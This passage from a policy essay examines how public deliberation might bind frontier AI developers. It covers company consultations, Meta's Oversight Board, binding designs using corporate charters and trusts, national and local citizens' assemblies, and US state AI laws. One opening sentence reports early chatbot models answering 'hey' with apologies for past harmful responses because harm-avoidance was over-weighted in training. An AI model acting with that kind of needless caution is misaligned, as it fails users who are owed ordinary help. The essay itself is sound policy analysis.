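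Technical choices unrelated to either constitution could matter just as much. Early versions of the models answered "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses, because the training gave too much weight to avoiding harm. The developers fixed this by changing this weighting. A citizen who had voted for a friendly chatbot would not have known that the result depended on such a setting.

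The experiment had a small effect on one product. When Anthropic trained its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. Abiri therefore overstates slightly when he writes that the company's product arm ignored the evidence. But he is right that the constitution of January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment. Askell, Carlsmith et al. (2026) thank their colleagues and outside reviewers in *Claude's Constitution*, but not the thousand Americans who took part in the experiment.

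Participants in the exercise never talked to each other, although Anthropic called it "an online deliberation process". Each voted alone on about 34 statements, with no briefing from experts. It was an unusually open survey, in which the public wrote most of the statements. Huang and colleagues agree that real deliberation might have produced a more considered result.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

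OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design the process. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants from the company's non-profit for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winners built tools for uses such as video discussions and crowdsourced audits of models.

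VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* reports that the teams soon ran into difficulties because opinions could change from one day to the next and people without good internet access were hard to reach. The news site Rappler reports encouraging results from one team. In its trial, participants became more likely to think the public capable of guiding AI, and 85% supported a clause requiring any policy to be updated regularly as AI improves.

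OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build on the prototypes. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, concludes that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done. Her verdict deserves some weight because advisers usually have reason to speak well of a programme they helped shape.

OpenAI had also heard advice on how to give such a process more force. In *Conversation with OpenAI*, a transcript from Taiwan's digital ministry (MODA), Audrey Tang, then the minister, recommended choosing participants by lottery. She also suggested promising in advance to answer the statements with the most support, for example all those above 85%. A company that makes this promise can still refuse what people ask for, but it can't choose which of their demands to discuss. An OpenAI staff member pointed out that people readily agree on vague statements but divide once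 the details appear. Tang suggested running the process for several weeks so that participants could return and fill in the details.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, looked at between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. They had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

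The researchers then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. The model had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training and not the Model Spec. Participants disagreed with the model most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

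OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted amendments. In the other, a model found patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the model missed, including that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

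The company's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered matters the participants had never discussed, such as whether a looser rule would make mass political manipulation easier. That concern is sensible, but an assembly could have heard it and answered it. The participants in this study never learned how the company would weigh their preferences, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI also says that changes are less likely the higher a rule stands in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

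This was a survey, but it had a more direct effect on a product than the grants did. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing participants' answers and for listing doubts about legitimacy among the study's limitations.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta is the only one of the three companies that has organised deliberation on a large scale. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, to hold a Community Forum on bullying in virtual reality. Landemore reports that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed the subject online in small groups. That is about 200 people per country, close to the average size of a deliberative poll.

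Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, this time on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants considered how open a chatbot should be about being a chatbot, how it should handle cultural differences, and how long a company should keep users' data.

Meta's forums were deliberative polls, so participants could change their minds because of another citizen's reasons, which nobody could do in the Anthropic or OpenAI studies. But Meta received percentages instead of recommendations, and had to decide for itself what they implied.

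Landemore considers the forums proof that large-scale online deliberation works and wants Meta to make them a permanent institution, but she does not credit them with changing a product. Meta also chose the topics, which were narrow and did not include whether the company should be building virtual worlds or chatbots at all.

### 80,508 interviews and a poll

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude that acted as an interviewer. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions and added its own follow-ups. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and a small team of researchers analysed them.

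An ordinary survey could not have collected so many long answers so quickly. Participants could also explain themselves. Many first asked for faster work, then said after a follow-up question that they really wanted to get home to their families.

The participants in Anthropic's interviews were Claude users who had volunteered. About 23,000 lived in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly three times as many people. The interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries, and Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have encouraged positive answers. The company says that it uses the findings in building Claude. It names further research that followed from them, but it doesn't name any rule that changed as a result.

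Anthropic's own polling shows why it matters to include people who don't use AI. Anthropic (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans conducted in November and December 2025. Of those who never used AI, 70% feared that it would lead to job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. The heaviest users, about 6% of the population, were also much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. A consultation that reaches people only through a chatbot would overrepresent frequent users and underrepresent people who never use AI. This is a problem for Landemore's plan to use the companies' platforms, even if a billion people reply.

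### The checklist applied

The table applies four of the five questions to each exercise. It omits the fifth, who had to respond, because the answer is the same for every exercise. No outsider could make any of the companies act on the results or explain why it hadn't.

| Exercise | Who set the question | Who chose the participants | Who paid | Who published the results | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
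| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | A survey company, on their criteria | Anthropic, at least for the training | Both organisers | Survey with statements by participants |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023–24 | OpenAI chose the theme, and the teams chose the details | Each team | OpenAI's non-profit | OpenAI and the teams | Ten prototypes |
| Community Forums, 2022–24 | Meta | Meta's partners | Meta | Meta and Stanford | Deliberative polls |
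| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Survey |
| Claude interviews, 2025 | Anthropic | Users volunteered | Anthropic | Anthropic | Survey of users |
| Public Record, 2025 | Anthropic | YouGov | Anthropic | Anthropic | Opinion poll |

The companies did best on publication. Anthropic and OpenAI released data from the 2023 and 2025 studies, so critics can check some of the conclusions. Few governments do as much after an assembly. The companies did worst at choosing the questions, because in each case a company decided what to ask about, and it nearly always asked how a product should behave.

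### The charge of legitimacy-seeking

Claudia Chwalisz, who co-wrote the OECD's study of 289 deliberative processes and now runs DemocracyNext, objects that a company can use such exercises to gain the appearance of public consent while keeping all of its power. In a Brussels speech, summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she asked whether processes commissioned by the organisations they are meant to govern are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". She says the companies keep control of the agenda, treat the results as advice, and use methods that fall short of democratic standards, such as excluding people who know little about AI.

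DemocracyNext promotes independent assemblies and so has an interest in the answer, but the record supports most of what she says. Austin quotes Sam Altman as recently saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. The public might like to discuss how many bad things to accept, and how bad, and an assembly is well suited to that question. OpenAI instead asked its 1,000 participants to rank chatbot answers.

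Companies can also use the word "democracy" to mean access to AI rather than a say in how it is governed. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues observe in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* that when Meta spoke of "democratizing AI", it meant letting more researchers use its models. They compare this to a 1950s chemistry set that contained uranium, which gave children access to nuclear materials but no say in nuclear policy.

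It is hard to know what executives intend. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators think the two companies' warnings are partly meant to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. The researchers who ran the consultations seem more modest. Huang and colleagues openly worry that their method might distract people from decisions about how companies are run. Even a sincere experiment can help a company resist regulation if a lobbyist later cites it as evidence that the public has already had its say.

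If the companies hoped to gain legitimacy through these consultations, they haven't gained much. In Anthropic's poll, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. Most respondents had probably never heard of the consultations, so the poll doesn't show whether knowing about them would increase trust.

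The usual defence is that only the companies can act quickly and reach so many people. Landemore argues that no government or broadcaster has ever been in two-way contact with so much of humanity at once. The companies also control the training. Anthropic doubts that it could have trained the 2023 models without close help from the method's inventors, who worked at Anthropic. An outside body with a perfect list of principles would still need a developer to put them into a model.

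This is a good reason for companies to cooperate with a consultation, but a weaker one for letting them run it. An assembly of a hundred people doesn't need access to a billion users, and a statistics agency can find its members by post. Anthropic hired YouGov when it wanted to hear from people who don't use AI. Speed also matters little if a company doesn't make use of it. Anthropic published the results of its experiment in October 2023 and its new constitution 27 months later. That was long enough to hold a citizens' assembly of average length and then spend a year on the drafting.

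### What Meta's Oversight Board can bind

A company can create an institution with limited power to overrule it. Facebook (now Meta) set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about individual posts. The board is the most developed example of a technology company giving away part of its authority, but it isn't a mini-public, because its members are lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians.

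The independence of Facebook's Oversight Board rests mainly on how it is funded and how its members are appointed. Facebook put $130 million into a trust before the board began work, so that the company couldn't cut off the funds after an unwelcome decision. The trustees formally appoint the members and can't remove them for how they decide a case.

If Meta's Oversight Board rules that a post should go back up, Meta has to restore it unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta has to reply to those recommendations, normally within 60 days, but can reject them.

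The case of Donald Trump's account shows the limits of the board's power. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and referred the case to the board. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite one. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook complied, but it decided for itself that the suspension would last two years. Facebook also declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, and the board could not compel it to.

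Meta can also change the rules that the board applies. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board first. Three months later the board criticised the changes as hasty, but it couldn't reverse them. Courts are similarly limited when a parliament changes the law, but voters can remove the parliament.

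An assembly set up the same way might have the final say on whether a chatbot should have refused a particular request, while the developer could still rewrite the chatbot's constitution the next day. For frontier AI, the policies matter more than the individual cases, because a decision to train or release a model affects everybody, while a mistaken answer affects one user.

### Designs that would bind a company

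The simplest improvement is for a company to make a promise before anyone knows the result. It could publish the remit, agree to answer every recommendation within 90 days, and commit to adopting any that it doesn't reject with reasons, so that silence would count as acceptance. This promise would be easy to make, but a company could also break it with few consequences, and Chwalisz's objection about power would remain.

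A duty is harder to escape if it is in the company's charter, the legal document that creates the company and limits what its directors may do. The charter could, for example, bar the company from adopting a new constitution for its models until an independent assembly has reviewed the draft, or require a two-thirds vote of the directors to reject the assembly's advice.

Somebody must be able to enforce the duty. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Both are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. An assembly member without such a stake could not sue.

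An independent trust could fill this gap. The company would give it a special share with no claim on profits but with the right to sue over the assembly clause and veto changes to it. The trust would hire the organisers, run the lottery and publish the report. It would also need money that the company couldn't take back. An endowment of $25 million earning 4% would yield $1 million a year, about the cost of the most expensive British assemblies.

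Anthropic already has a trust that can choose most of its directors, which shows that investors will accept such an arrangement. But when the company described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Investors might insist on a similar power over an assembly. The company could make that power harder to abuse by requiring a year's notice and a public vote of the assembly's members before any change took effect.

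Appointing the trustees is also a problem, because whoever appoints them can influence everything else. If the company does it, the assembly's independence depends on whom the company picks. Members of each assembly could instead elect one trustee when they finish their work, so that after a few years most trustees would have been elected by people chosen by lottery.

Lawyers would have to draft the clause carefully, since a company can obey a rule and move the decision to something the rule doesn't cover. Abiri notes that Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline models, and that the company told *Time* magazine it wouldn't necessarily train models for the US military on the same document. An assembly with a veto over "the constitution" would have no say over models the document doesn't cover. A better clause would apply to every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute,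 whoever the customer was.

The assembly would also need evidence. The trust's agreement with the company could let specialists inspect unreleased models and report to the members, with a serving or retired judge settling disputes about what to keep secret. Landemore and Tang warn that evaluators can't reassure a developer's rivals if the developer hires them and they use its definition of danger. The trust should therefore choose the specialists, and the assembly should set the level of risk they test for.

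Even the best of these designs binds only the company that adopts it. If an assembly made Anthropic delay a model by six months, OpenAI and Google could keep developing theirs, and Anthropic's shareholders would soon question the agreement. A company is most likely to accept a strict clause when its competitors have to accept the same one, and no company can impose a clause on the others.

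## Turning recommendations into rules that bind developers

A legislature can bind all AI developers, whereas a company can bind only itself. Before an assembly's recommendations become law, they usually have to get past ministers, a parliament and sometimes the voters, any of whom can weaken or drop them. Assemblies in Ireland, British Columbia and France had very different results. None of these was about AI, but they have a longer record than the assemblies that were.

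### Ireland, British Columbia and France

Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens in 2016, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. The members spent five weekends considering the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, finishing in April 2017. 64% wanted to allow abortion for any reason in the final votes, most of them up to a set stage of pregnancy. Parliament had agreed beforehand to send the assembly's report to a committee of both houses, which reached similar conclusions that December. In a referendum on 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban. The new law took effect on 1 January 2019, twenty months after the assembly voted.

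British Columbia's government promised a referendum before its citizens' assembly met. The members spent most of 2004 studying voting systems, and in October they voted 146 to 7 to propose one in which voters rank the candidates. On 17 May 2005, 57.69% of voters supported the proposal, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. But the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39.09% supported the proposal. A government that promises a referendum can still make the proposal likely to fail by setting a high threshold.

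The French climate convention met from October 2019 to June 2020. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or to his ministers. A week after the members finished, he accepted 146 of their 149 proposals. He rejected a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on large dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. Parliament passed the main climate law in July 2021, with many of the proposals weakened or missing. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half.

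The Irish and Canadian assemblies each sent one clear main proposal to a referendum. The French convention sent 149 proposals to a government that could negotiate each one with ministries, industries and its own party. An assembly on frontier AI would probably do better with five precise recommendations than with fifty.

### Why uptake figures disagree

Uptake measures what share of an assembly's recommendations authorities put into effect, and how faithfully. By Macron's own count in June 2020, the French figure was 98%. In spring 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10% of the proposals unchanged, altered more than a third, and rejected about half.

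Both counts can be accurate, because Macron counted promises and Reporterre counted what the government had done with the text. The limit on domestic flights is a success if any restriction counts, a partial success if weakened versions get partial credit, and a failure if only the members' version counts. The result also depends on when the count is made, since a government may carry out a proposal years later or repeal one it had adopted.

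Uptake also depends on what counts as one recommendation. British Columbia's main proposal has an uptake of 0%, although most voters supported it. Ireland's assembly scores 100% on abortion, but the same 99 members also recommended fixed terms for parliament, which no government has introduced. The OECD's finding that authorities usually carried out more than half of the recommendations is also hard to interpret, because it could mean 51% or all of them.

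Counts of accepted recommendations don't measure importance. Suppose an assembly on frontier AI makes ten recommendations. The government accepts nine, including an information website and a yearly conference, but rejects the tenth, which would require a licence for large training runs. Uptake is 90%, but developers carry on as before. Members can rank their recommendations in the report so that anyone can check what happened to the top three.

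### Public assemblies on AI

Public bodies and universities have begun to hold assemblies on AI. The table lists four recent mini-publics and a Scottish event that resembled one.

| Event | Participants | Meetings | Result | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, February–April 2024 | 60, by lottery | Three weekends | Nine key messages | A promise to pass them on to politicians |
| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40, by lottery | Four days | 20 proposals | None required |
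| Edinburgh, spring 2026 | 99, mostly from interested organisations | One day | 16 recommendations | None required |
| Snohomish County, from May 2026 | 40, by lottery | Three weekends | 35 recommendations | The county council recognised the work and will consider adopting them |
| Brussels region, from October 2026 | About 65, by lottery | Several sessions | Due in February 2027 | Still to come |

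Belgium's foreign ministry convened its panel while the country chaired the Council of the European Union. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed all three weekends and describe them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The panel first met eleven weeks after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, too late to influence Europe's main law on the subject. Press Club Brussels notes that members worried about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and that EU policy did not sufficiently cover either.

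The Belgian organisers also asked for something too general to adopt or reject. Members produced a vision of what is desirable in AI, not a list of recommendations, according to *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the panel. They presented it to politicians and companies in May 2024 (Mehr Demokratie, *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, 2024). One of its nine messages, that AI should help workers without replacing them, does not commit a minister who agrees with it to any action.

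Petit and Oleart call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning that it gave existing policy the appearance of public support. They report that the organisers thought members were too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" members' views. None of the more than 40 experts came from trade unions or digital rights groups. Petit and Oleart can't show what members would have concluded after hearing from these groups, and they could follow only the French-speaking working groups. But changing the speakers because of members' opinions is a serious fault in any assembly.

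EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva organized the Swiss assembly. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 7,000 letters produced 734 survey responses and 177 volunteers, and that a weighted lottery chose 40 of the volunteers. Members proposed a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit whether AI is used ethically, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The proposals are specific enough for a parliament to act on, but no public authority had agreed to respond to them.

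Members also asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL had organised and partly funded the assembly, and one of its professors gave the main introduction to the subject. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently didn't feel pushed. But an organiser that could gain from a recommendation should leave that part of the briefing to someone else.

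The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls the Edinburgh event a stakeholder assembly, with participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. It was not a citizens' assembly. The university's full report, *Governing the Future* (2026), says that the university itself presents the recommendations, which the discussions "shaped". One recommendation is that the British government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI.

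An Irish parliamentary committee on AI has also called for a citizens' assembly. The call was one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, which RTÉ covered in December 2025. The committee repeated it six months later, according to *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties.

An assembly's recommendations can make it into a bill and still not become law, as happened in Canada. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of Canadian assemblies on online speech that recommended a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and more openness about algorithms. A 2024 government bill would have created a regulator and an ombudsperson for online safety, though the assemblies were only one of several influences on it. The bill lapsed when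 the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

### Snohomish County's 35 recommendations

Snohomish County's assembly is the best documented of the AI assemblies that a government has agreed to hear. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports 40 residents starting work on the weekend of 2 May. KNKX, a local public radio station, reports 29 in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), so some members may have dropped out. Each member received $500.

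The members wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and they wanted humans to make all final decisions. They also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees to classify the county's AI systems by risk and plan audits. One group suggested that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought 5% was more appropriate. An assembly could also set this kind of threshold for a frontier model.

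A recommendation needed 80% support to pass. A proposal that the county use AI to help employees rather than replace whole departments won 79%, which in a group of this size was one vote short. The high threshold makes the 35 successful recommendations harder to dismiss, but it also excluded the members' main statement about jobs. The final report still lists proposals that won more than 50% as having "broad support".

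The council's response has been friendly but vague. Members presented their report in July, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Councillors had told KNKX that they would consider adopting the recommendations into law, a much weaker commitment than promising to answer each one. The county executive had kept its own staff from speaking to the assembly, to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected that they were writing rules for people they couldn't question.

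Some members wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but the facilitators kept bringing them back to the county's own use of AI. These members wrote their proposals in their spare time, and the organisers eventually agreed to put them in an appendix. The organisers explained that they had to concentrate on what the county controls directly. But the county also controls where companies may build, which is probably its strongest power over the AI industry, and the remit left this out. In June, the same council stopped data-centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*).

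### What nobody has asked an assembly

None of the five events in the table was set up to decide whether developers should train or release a particular kind of frontier model. Those in Edinburgh, Snohomish County and Brussels dealt mainly with public services, data, infrastructure and the environment. The Brussels assembly is a standing body on climate policy, and AI is one part of its current topic, responsible digital technology (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

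The Belgian and Swiss assemblies had broader remits, so members could have brought up training themselves. The Swiss members came closest when they called for a limit on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. They didn't say who should impose the limit or how to measure it.

Five events are a small sample. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) announces a collection of more than 80 participatory and deliberative processes on AI from the last five years, with over 200,000 participants, and some of these may have discussed frontier models. But the pattern is easy to explain, because governments and universities ask about things they can change, such as how a county's staff write emails. Asking about training makes sense only if the commissioning body, or someone who has promised to listen to it, has power over a developer.

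### The powers that can reach a developer

Governments have at least six kinds of power over developers. Some apply to the training of a model, while others apply only to its sale or to the data centers it runs in.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-state law | California, for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google | Require safety plans, incident reports and inspections | Congress or the courts can override it |
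| Federal law | Congress and the president | Require permission to train or release a model | The current administration prefers a voluntary accord |
| Market access | The European Union and other large markets | Set conditions for offering a model there | It does little about training and internal use elsewhere |
| Procurement | Any government that buys AI | Demand audits and disclosure in contracts | A developer can give up the contract |
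| Data-centre permits | Counties, cities and energy regulators | Delay construction or attach conditions | A developer can build elsewhere |
| Public compute | Governments with supercomputers | Set rules for models trained on them | The leading developers don't need it |

Of these ways to bind developers, federal law is the strongest but currently the least available, and conditions on the use of public compute are the weakest. The Swiss members mentioned Apertus, an open model that researchers trained on Alps, a public supercomputer with about 10,750 advanced chips. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Conditions on the use of Alps could make Apertus a good example for others, but they wouldn't restrain OpenAI.

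A government can act on an assembly's advice within months through procurement, because it doesn't need a new law to decide what it will buy. If Snohomish County adopted the assembly members' limit on error rates, any company that wanted the county's business would have to meet it. One county's contracts matter little to a developer, but it would find the same terms hard to ignore if fifty states used them.

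### Where an assembly could fit into existing laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each company sets its own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous. The legislature could ask an assembly to set a tolerable level of risk, then amend the law to require every plan to meet that level or explain why it doesn't.

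SB 53 also requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The department could put part of that question to a citizens' jury and publish the jury's answer next to its own. This would be cheap and would probably not need a new law, but the jury would influence only who has to follow the rules.

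New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. A citizens' panel could review a year of these reports, after specialists had removed any dangerous details, and recommend which kinds of incident should delay a model's release. The state would then have to give its regulator the power to order the delay.

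Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. An assembly could decide what the public most needs auditors to find out, such as whether a company has ever gone against its own safety staff. An assembly of average length takes about fifteen months, so it would miss the start of 2028 even if the state began planning now, but a citizens' jury could finish in time.

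These three laws mostly require developers to disclose and report information. The EU's AI Act goes further because the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The code of practice under the Act lets developers propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, though what risk is acceptable is again a question for citizens. The Act provides for a scientific panel and an advisory forum of companies, academics and campaigners, but no body chosen by lottery.

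The European Commission already runs European Citizens' Panels, which began in 2022, and its *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* marks the end of the latest one. It could convene a panel before each formal review of the AI Act and commit to responding to it in the review. The Belgian panel shows why the timing matters, since members who start after the negotiators have finished can only comment on the result.

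### Why location matters more than exposure

An assembly's power over a developer comes from the government that backs it. California has about 39 million people, roughly 0.5% of the world's population, so Californians would hold half a seat on average in a world assembly of 100. But if California's legislature agreed to act on an assembly's advice, an assembly of 100 Californians could change what four of the five leading American developers do.

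People elsewhere may have as much to lose. If a frontier model helped somebody start an epidemic, Lagos might suffer more than San Francisco. An assembly in Lagos could persuade Nigeria's parliament to regulate what developers sell in Nigeria, but the developers could leave that market at little cost and train the same model anyway. This is unfair, but making the Nigerian assembly larger or more representative wouldn't give it any more power.

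A state can regulate companies that do business there, wherever they have their offices. New York has passed a law although none of the five companies has its headquarters there. A developer could move its headquarters out of California, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it went to Texas, but to escape the state's rules altogether it might have to give up its customers in one of the world's largest economies, as well as many of its researchers.

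Governments of large markets also have some power to bind developers based elsewhere. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later with new privacy options and age checks. The European Union could demand much more, but a developer can keep a model out of Europe and still use it for its own research in San Francisco.

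Ireland has more power over AI developers than its size would suggest, because several have their European headquarters in Dublin and its data protection regulator often supervises them on behalf of the whole EU. In 2024 the regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Musk's Grok models, and X agreed to stop. If Ireland's government ever convenes the assembly on AI that a parliamentary committee wants, members could usefully discuss what data companies may train on. They would have less influence over model releases, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

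California has the most power over developers but may also be the most reluctant to use it, because it depends heavily on income tax from technology workers and investors. Members of a Californian assembly might reasonably worry that delaying development would cost the state money for schools, while people in Lagos would bear much of the risk of going ahead. The legislature could require the assembly to hear witnesses from other countries and publish an estimate of how its recommendations would affect them. But politicians whom only Californians can remove would still make the final decision.

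The federal government could also take away a state's power to bind developers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace those laws with a weaker federal one. A California assembly's recommendations would be safest if they relied on the state powers that are hardest to override, such as deciding what the state itself buys.

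### Duties to respond and standing councils

The simplest way to give an assembly's report some force is to require the government to answer it. A law can give the government 90 days to accept, change or reject each recommendation, with reasons, and then require the legislature to debate the reply. The government can still say no, but it has to do so in public, and a court can order it to reply if it misses the deadline.

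Weaker versions only require officials to consider the recommendations. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, wants international bodies to create "docking points" where officials hear and consider the results of public deliberation from around the world. That would have helped the Belgian members, whose messages had no designated recipient. But officials can consider a report carefully and then forget it, so a docking point should also require them to answer in writing by a deadline.

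Most assemblies disband before they can find out whether anybody acted on their recommendations. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 assemblies worldwide, of which only about 25 have become permanent institutions. The paper defines permanent institutions as more than one-off processes, usually with a basis in law or regulation.

Ostbelgien, with fewer than 80,000 people, has the best-known example. Its parliament voted unanimously in 2019 to create the standing council, whose members serve for 18 months. The council convenes panels of 25 to 50 other citizens, which present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the responsible minister have to say what they will do, justify any refusal and later report on progress. The council monitors this follow-up, so politicians can't escape a recommendation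 by waiting for the panel to disband.

A council like this would be valuable in California because it could choose an assembly's topic. Legislators who depend on developers' donations might never ask an assembly about training, but a standing council could put the question to one and oblige the legislators to respond. It could also track a recommendation through the years of drafting, amendment and litigation that often follow a law on technology.

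Barry and colleagues credit Paris's permanent assembly with more durable policies because citizens and legislators draft them together. In 2024 the city council passed a bill on homelessness that the assembly had prepared. Joint drafting addresses a problem that the French climate convention ran into, since officials can't easily call a text unworkable after helping to write it. But officials can also talk members out of an idea before the public hears of it, so the assembly should publish its own version before joint drafting begins.

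### Referendums

A referendum can make an assembly's proposal law even if politicians dislike it, but someone has to put it on the ballot. In Ireland and British Columbia, that depended on the government. In California, citizens can do it themselves by collecting enough signatures, recently about 550,000 for an ordinary law. The legislature can't change a law passed this way unless the law itself allows it or voters agree.

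An assembly could write a ballot measure that binds developers, and a campaign group could collect the signatures to put it to a vote. Oregon has a related practice. Since 2010, panels of about two dozen voters chosen by lottery have studied some of the state's ballot measures and written a page of findings and arguments on each for the official voters' pamphlet.

The main danger of using ballot measures is corporate spending. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million backing a Californian measure that exempted them from a labour law, and it passed. Frontier developers could afford far more. Ballot measures are also hard to amend, a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months. It would be safer for voters to create the institution and define its powers, and let a standing panel set the numerical thresholds.

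### Signs that a government is ignoring the results

Some warning signs appear before an assembly finishes its work. The government may already have settled the main law, as in Belgium, or the remit may leave out the most important powers, as in Snohomish County. Organisers may replace speakers when members become too critical. Members should also be suspicious if nobody can name the official who will answer their report.

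After a panel ends, policymakers often quote its recommendations selectively. Petit and Oleart also observed a 2023 EU panel of 150 citizens on virtual worlds, such as Facebook's metaverse. The Commission's policy paper that July mostly kept the panel's 23 recommendations separate from its own plans and used them to support points it was already making. Only one recommendation mentioned binding legislation, so the Commission had little to resist. The panel had been asked how to develop "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, so whether to develop them at all was not on its agenda.

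A government can also accept a recommendation but change its meaning. In 2021, an Irish assembly on gender equality proposed that the constitution oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government's version said only that the state would "strive" to support it, and in March 2024 nearly 74% of voters rejected the amendment. Opponents had many different reasons, so the result doesn't show that the assembly's wording, which was not on the ballot, would have passed.

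For frontier AI, the equivalent would be turning "developers must delay the release" into "developers should consider delaying the release". Anyone can check for this by comparing the recommendation and the law on who has to act, by when, and what happens if they don't.

A government is more honest when it rejects a proposal openly than when it weakens it quietly. Macron rejected three French proposals immediately and in public, so people could argue with him about them. It was much harder to argue about the many proposals that changed gradually as ministries drafted the law. The members met once more in February 2021 to judge the government's response, and gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. An assembly on AI should have the funding and the right to do the same a year after its report, with an independent specialist to tell members what developers have changed.

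## Using a global assembly to slow a race

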